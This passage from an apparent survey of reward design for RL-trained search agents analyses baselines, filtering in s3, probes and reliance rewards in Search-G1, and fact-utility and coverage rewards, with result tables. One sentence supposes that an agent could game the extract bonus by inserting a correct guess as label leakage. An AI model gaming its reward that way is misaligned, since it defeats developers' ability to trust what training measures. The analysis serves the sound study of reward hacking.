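Since the trouble comes from the reader's prior knowledge, it may seem natural to reward the accuracy gain instead of accuracy. If *b* is the reader's closed-book accuracy on the question, each reward becomes *r*ᵢ − *b*. But *b* is the same for all five attempts, so the group's mean also falls by *b*:

(*r*ᵢ − *b*) − (mean − *b*) = *r*ᵢ − mean.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the standard deviation either. With a baseline of 0.95, the rewards 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 become 0.05 four times and −0.95 once, and the failed attempt still has an advantage of −1.79. Using the reader's accuracy on ordinary search results as the baseline, instead of its closed-book accuracy, makes no difference because that baseline is also the same for the whole group.

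Multiplying all the rewards for a question by the same positive number also fails, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor and the division cancels it. A developer who wants familiar questions to count for less has to reduce the advantages for those questions after the division or leave the questions out.

A baseline can help only if it differs between attempts in an informative way. Sampling a new closed-book answer for each attempt would make the baselines differ, but only by random noise. The comparison conditions in IG-Search and CIPO vary informatively because they keep each attempt's own queries and reasoning.

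The older algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each attempt with that prediction instead of with other attempts in a group. If the network learns to predict the baseline from the question, subtracting the baseline lowers the reward and the prediction equally, so the baseline mostly cancels here too.

### Training on questions that ordinary search fails

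Jiang and colleagues' s3 removes many uninformative questions before training. Its searcher, Qwen2.5-7B, begins with the three documents that an ordinary search for the question returns. It then writes its own queries, selects up to three documents from each set of results and decides when to stop. A frozen reader, Qwen2.5-14B, answers using the selected documents. The reward, Gain Beyond RAG, is the reader's accuracy with those documents minus its accuracy with ordinary search results. An answer scores 1 if it contains the gold answer or a language model judges that it does, and 0 otherwise. This rule accepted 96.4% of the answers that human annotators considered correct, while exact match accepted 15.8%.

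Before training, the researchers calculated the reader's accuracy with ordinary search results for every question and kept only the questions where it was 0. This reduced the training set from 169,615 questions to 70,286. On the remaining questions,

Gain Beyond RAG = Acc(reader with s3's documents) − 0,

which is plain accuracy. The subtraction has no effect after the filter, so any benefit from the baseline comes from the choice of questions.

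The filter is based on ordinary search results, not closed-book accuracy, so it keeps questions that the reader could have answered from memory but got wrong because the search results misled it. The searcher can earn the full reward on these questions by leaving out the misleading document. This improves the system but gives the reader no information beyond its prior knowledge. The filter also removes every question on which s3 could do worse than ordinary search, so training never penalises the searcher for making the reader answer them wrongly.

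The s3 evaluation used complete test sets, which include the easy questions. The table shows average accuracy over six datasets with three frozen readers. Training used only the 14B model as the reader.

| Documents given to the reader | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 34.5% | 38.9% |
| Ordinary search results | 48.5% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Documents found by Search-R1 | 54.0% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
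| Documents found by s3 | 56.1% | 57.6% | 58.9% |

With the 7B reader, ordinary retrieval adds 17.2 points to closed-book accuracy and s3 adds another 7.6. The gain over ordinary retrieval is about as large with the other two readers, so the searcher did not just learn what suits the 14B model. Most of this gain comes from multi-hop questions. The 7B reader gained 12.4 points on HotpotQA but 4.0 on TriviaQA, where ordinary retrieval had already brought it to 74.5%. The advantage of s3's documents over Search-R1's is only 1 to 2 points on average, and on MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset, Search-R1's documents were better for all three readers.

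Not penalizing spoiled answers did little harm overall. On five medical datasets, Claude 3 Haiku averaged 65.3% without documents, 65.1% with ordinary Wikipedia results and 68.3% with s3's selection. On one of the five, MMLU-Med, accuracy was 76.0% with s3's documents, compared with 77.9% with ordinary results and 76.4% without documents.

s3 trained on about 2,400 questions in under two hours, compared with 170,000 questions and 63 hours for Search-R1. It isn't clear how much of this efficiency comes from the filter. The two methods also differ in their scoring rule, in how they select documents and in whether the reader is frozen. Jiang and colleagues' ablations change the scoring rule, the first query and the document selection, but they don't remove the filter.

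The choice of reader also affects the reward. *QAgent* (2025) trained one search agent with each of two frozen readers. The 7B reader gave higher and steadier rewards than the 3B reader, which the researchers attribute to its greater knowledge, but the agent trained with the 3B reader generalised slightly better. A higher average reward after switching to a stronger reader therefore doesn't mean the evidence has improved.

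### Questions that pass the filter by chance

Filtering creates a new problem if the reader samples its answers. Suppose the reader answers a question correctly 30% of the time with ordinary search results. On the one trial used for filtering, it happens to fail, so the question stays in the training set with a recorded baseline of 0. If the selector now supplies evidence that changes nothing, the reader will still succeed 30% of the time. The expected gain appears to be

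0.30 − 0 = 0.30,

although the true gain is zero. Out of 1,000 such questions, about 700 would pass the filter, and useless evidence would appear to correct 210 of them.

Requiring several failures reduces the problem. Suppose half of the questions have a success rate of 0.30 and the other half can't be answered with ordinary results. The average success rate of the remaining questions is 0.12 after one failure each and 0.06 after four. Using one set of answers to choose the questions and a fresh set to calculate the baseline removes this bias from the measured gain. A reader at temperature zero would repeat its wrong answer to an identical prompt, but a trivial change to the documents could still change a borderline answer and have a similar effect.

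The false gain of 0.30 matters more for evaluation than for training because it is another constant that cancels within the group, though the randomness behind it remains. At a success rate of 0.30, 83% of groups of five are mixed even if all five sets of documents are equally useless. Some developers choose questions of medium difficulty to get the most mixed groups, but a mixed group alone doesn't show that the evidence caused the differences. To check, they could give the reader the same documents five times and count how often its answers differ.

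### When the reader changes during training

Jiang and colleagues could run their filter once because their reader was frozen, but a search agent's recall can change as it trains. Suppose an agent's closed-book success rate on a question rises from 0.30 to 0.90 during training. If the agent can ignore unhelpful documents, the chance of a mixed group with useless evidence falls from 0.83 to 0.41, and most of the remaining mixed groups contain only one failure. A filter based on the original model would still classify the question as hard.

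Retesting closed-book accuracy throughout training keeps the filter current but takes extra computation. *Search-G1* reduces this computation by training probes to predict test results from the agent's internal state. One probe uses the agent's state at the end of the prompt, before any search, to predict *b*, the probability that the agent could answer correctly without searching. The other predicts *d*, the probability that the agent's answer would change if someone deleted the retrieved documents and kept its reasoning.

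The researchers run the actual tests on 300 separate questions and refit both probes about every 25 training updates. This requires up to 1,800 extra answers per cycle of 16,000 training attempts, whereas deleting the documents from every attempt that used search could require 16,000.

The probes soon fail if they are not refitted. The researchers measured them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the results on 2WikiMultiHopQA (2WikiQA) after 150 updates.

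| What the probe predicts | Model size | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer depends on the documents | 3B | 0.589 | 0.878 |
| Whether the answer depends on the documents | 7B | 0.608 | 0.891 |
| Whether the agent needs to search | 3B | 0.482 | 0.786 |
| Whether the agent needs to search | 7B | 0.501 | 0.804 |

The agent's knowledge probably changed much less than these figures suggest. On the same 300 questions, the 3B model could answer 115 closed-book after 25 updates and 122 after 75. The probes may have failed mainly because training changed the internal representations they read. Using the original probes throughout training lowered the 3B agent's final exact match only from 36.8% to 35.7%, but the agent searched 3.2 times per question instead of 2.8.

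### Separating equally correct attempts

*Search-G1* uses the two predictions to give different rewards to attempts that are equally correct. An invalid output gets −0.1 and a wrong answer gets 0.05. The rewards for correct answers are

- 1 + 0.5*b* for an answer without searching
- 1 + 0.6*d*(1 − *b*) for an answer after searching, minus 0.02 if the agent searched more than once.

Every correct answer therefore earns more than any wrong one. The table shows the rewards for correct attempts with at most one search.

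| How the agent reached the answer | Probably knows it (*b* = 0.9) | Probably doesn't know it (*b* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| Searched and relied on the documents (*d* = 0.9) | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Searched but did not rely on them (*d* = 0.1) | 1.01 | 1.05 |

The reward favours direct answers when the agent probably knows the answer, and reliance on the documents when it probably doesn't. But *b* is the same for every attempt at a question, so group-relative training can cancel its effect. Suppose the agent searches once in each of five attempts and always answers correctly, with *d* at 0.9 in four attempts and 0.1 in the fifth. The fifth attempt gets an advantage of −1.79 in both columns of the table, so training favours the attempts that depended on the documents even when the agent knows the answer. The preference for direct answers has an effect only if at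 least one of the five attempts answers directly and correctly.

The researchers proved this in general, and their ablations show that *b* still matters in practice. Removing the factor (1 − *b*) lowered the 3B agent's exact match on 2WikiQA from 36.8% to 34.7%, and shuffling the factor's values between questions lowered exact match to 34.1%.

The reward distinguished between attempts in 47–49% of the groups with tied exact-match scores on Natural Questions, and in about 92% on 2WikiQA. These differences seem to reflect the quality of the evidence. Among correct attempts that used search on 2WikiQA, an attempt's advantage had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings of how well its documents supported the answer. The correlation fell to 0.02 when the researchers shuffled the values of *d* within each group.

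In a larger human audit, three annotators judged whether the retrieved evidence supported 180 correct answers from each method. All the methods used the 3B model.

| Method | Fully supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Search-G1 without the reliance reward | 45.0% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5 judging the evidence | 67.8% | 8.3% |
| Search-G1 | 73.3% | 5.0% |

The Search-R1 agent here was adapted to include a fixed bonus for correct direct answers in its reward. The third row is an agent trained with GPT-5 judging whether the evidence supported its answers. Each method's sample came from its own correct answers, so the questions differed. The researchers therefore compared the methods on 600 shared questions, giving full credit for supported answers and correct direct answers, and half credit for partly supported ones. Search-G1 scored 0.360 and the GPT-5 method 0.355,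 with 95% intervals that overlap almost completely. Search-G1 also gave slightly more direct answers, which count as grounded in this score even though they have no evidence. Search-G1's clearest advantage over the GPT-5 method is that it needs no calls to an outside judge during training.

Search-G1's advantage in accuracy is also uncertain. On Natural Questions, it reached an exact match of 45.3% with the 3B model and 51.2% with the 7B model. In both cases it scored about 10 points higher than Search-R1 and searched about 1.2 fewer times per question, and these differences are statistically significant. But its lead over the most accurate competing method was not significant, at 1.6 points with the 3B model (95% interval from −1.2 to 4.4) and 1.7 with the 7B model (from −0.6 to 4.0). With the 3B model, neither the number of searches nor the share of answers that stayed the same in a swap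 test was significantly better than the best competing result. All these estimates rest on four training runs per method.

The improvement over Search-R1 also transferred poorly to other datasets. When the researchers trained both agents on Natural Questions, the difference was 10.1 points on that dataset but less than 1 point on each of three multi-hop datasets, where none of the differences was statistically clear.

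### Rewarding what the searches find

Developers can also reward the evidence directly, which helps when every attempt gives a wrong answer. Zhong and colleagues have their agent write a short extract after each search, and add 0.2 to the reward if the extracts contain the gold answer. An attempt that found the answer but failed to use it can then score higher than one that never found it. But the agent writes the extracts itself, so it could earn the bonus by inserting a correct guess. Requiring exact quotations from the search results would prevent this form of label leakage.

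*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) estimates the value of individual facts from the attempts in which they appear. The agent records facts as it searches, and the method groups those with the same meaning. If a fact appears in *N* attempts and *S* of them succeed, its score is

(*S* + 0.5) / (*N* + 1) − the group's success rate.

The added constants keep one lucky success from giving a fact an estimated success rate of 1. A fact that appears in only one attempt, which succeeds, gets 0.75 instead. The formula also gives nonzero scores when every attempt in the group has the same outcome. If all five attempts succeed, a fact found in only one of them scores 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. If all five fail, it scores 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. The method therefore slightly discourages the agent from collecting facts on questions it always answers correctly, and encourages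 it on questions it always gets wrong.

Removing these step-by-step rewards lowered the 7B agent's average exact match over seven datasets from 51.2% to 40.5%. Some of that drop probably comes from the agent's unusual design, which makes it work from its recorded facts instead of the full text of earlier searches. An ordinary Search-R1 agent of the same size reached 43.2% with a reward based only on its answers.

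Huang and colleagues compared three rewards for training Qwen3-4B as a retrieval agent on 14,000 questions with annotated supporting passages. *Coverage* is the share of a question's sub-questions for which the agent has found all the supporting passages. *Coverage with dependencies* counts a sub-question only if the agent has also found the evidence for the earlier steps. *Answer match* checks whether any retrieved document contains the gold answer.

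One of their example questions is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A search found that Naratheinkha reigned in those years and that Narathu was a king of the Pagan dynasty, but not that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Coverage is 2/3, but coverage with dependencies is only 1/3, because the passage about the dynasty doesn't count until a search finds that Narathu was the father.

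The researchers added each reward to training in two ways. A *shared bonus* raises the reward for the whole attempt, while *local credit* affects only the query that found the evidence. The table shows average F1 over seven datasets, which was 51.25% when training used answer scores alone.

| Retrieval reward | Shared bonus | Local credit |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64% | 54.34% |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82% | 52.96% |
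| Answer match | 52.66% | 53.51% |

The shared bonuses differ by less than 0.2 points, too little to rank them with 3,197 test questions. Local credit for coverage did best, improving on answer scores alone by 3.1 points. Much of this gain comes from linking each query to its own results. When the researchers shuffled the credit among attempts at the same question, F1 fell to 52.22% for coverage and to 50.39% for answer match, which is lower than with no retrieval reward.

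Breaking ties explains only part of the improvement. F1 was 52.07% when local credit for coverage was given only in groups with tied answer scores, and 54.02%, close to the full result, when it was given only in the other groups. Information about the evidence can therefore still help in groups with mixed scores, as expected if some of their successes and failures are due to luck. Both restrictions also reduced the total credit, so they don't cleanly separate the two effects.

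The reward mainly improved the agent's searching. On 1,200 separate questions, local credit raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0%, with almost no increase in the number of searches. At the same coverage, the agent's answers were about as good as those of the agent trained on answer scores alone.

None of these three retrieval rewards depends on whether the agent could have answered without the passage, so a passage that names Canberra earns the same credit either way. Coverage is therefore a good reward for an agent whose users need to check its answers, but it also credits searches that give the agent no new information.
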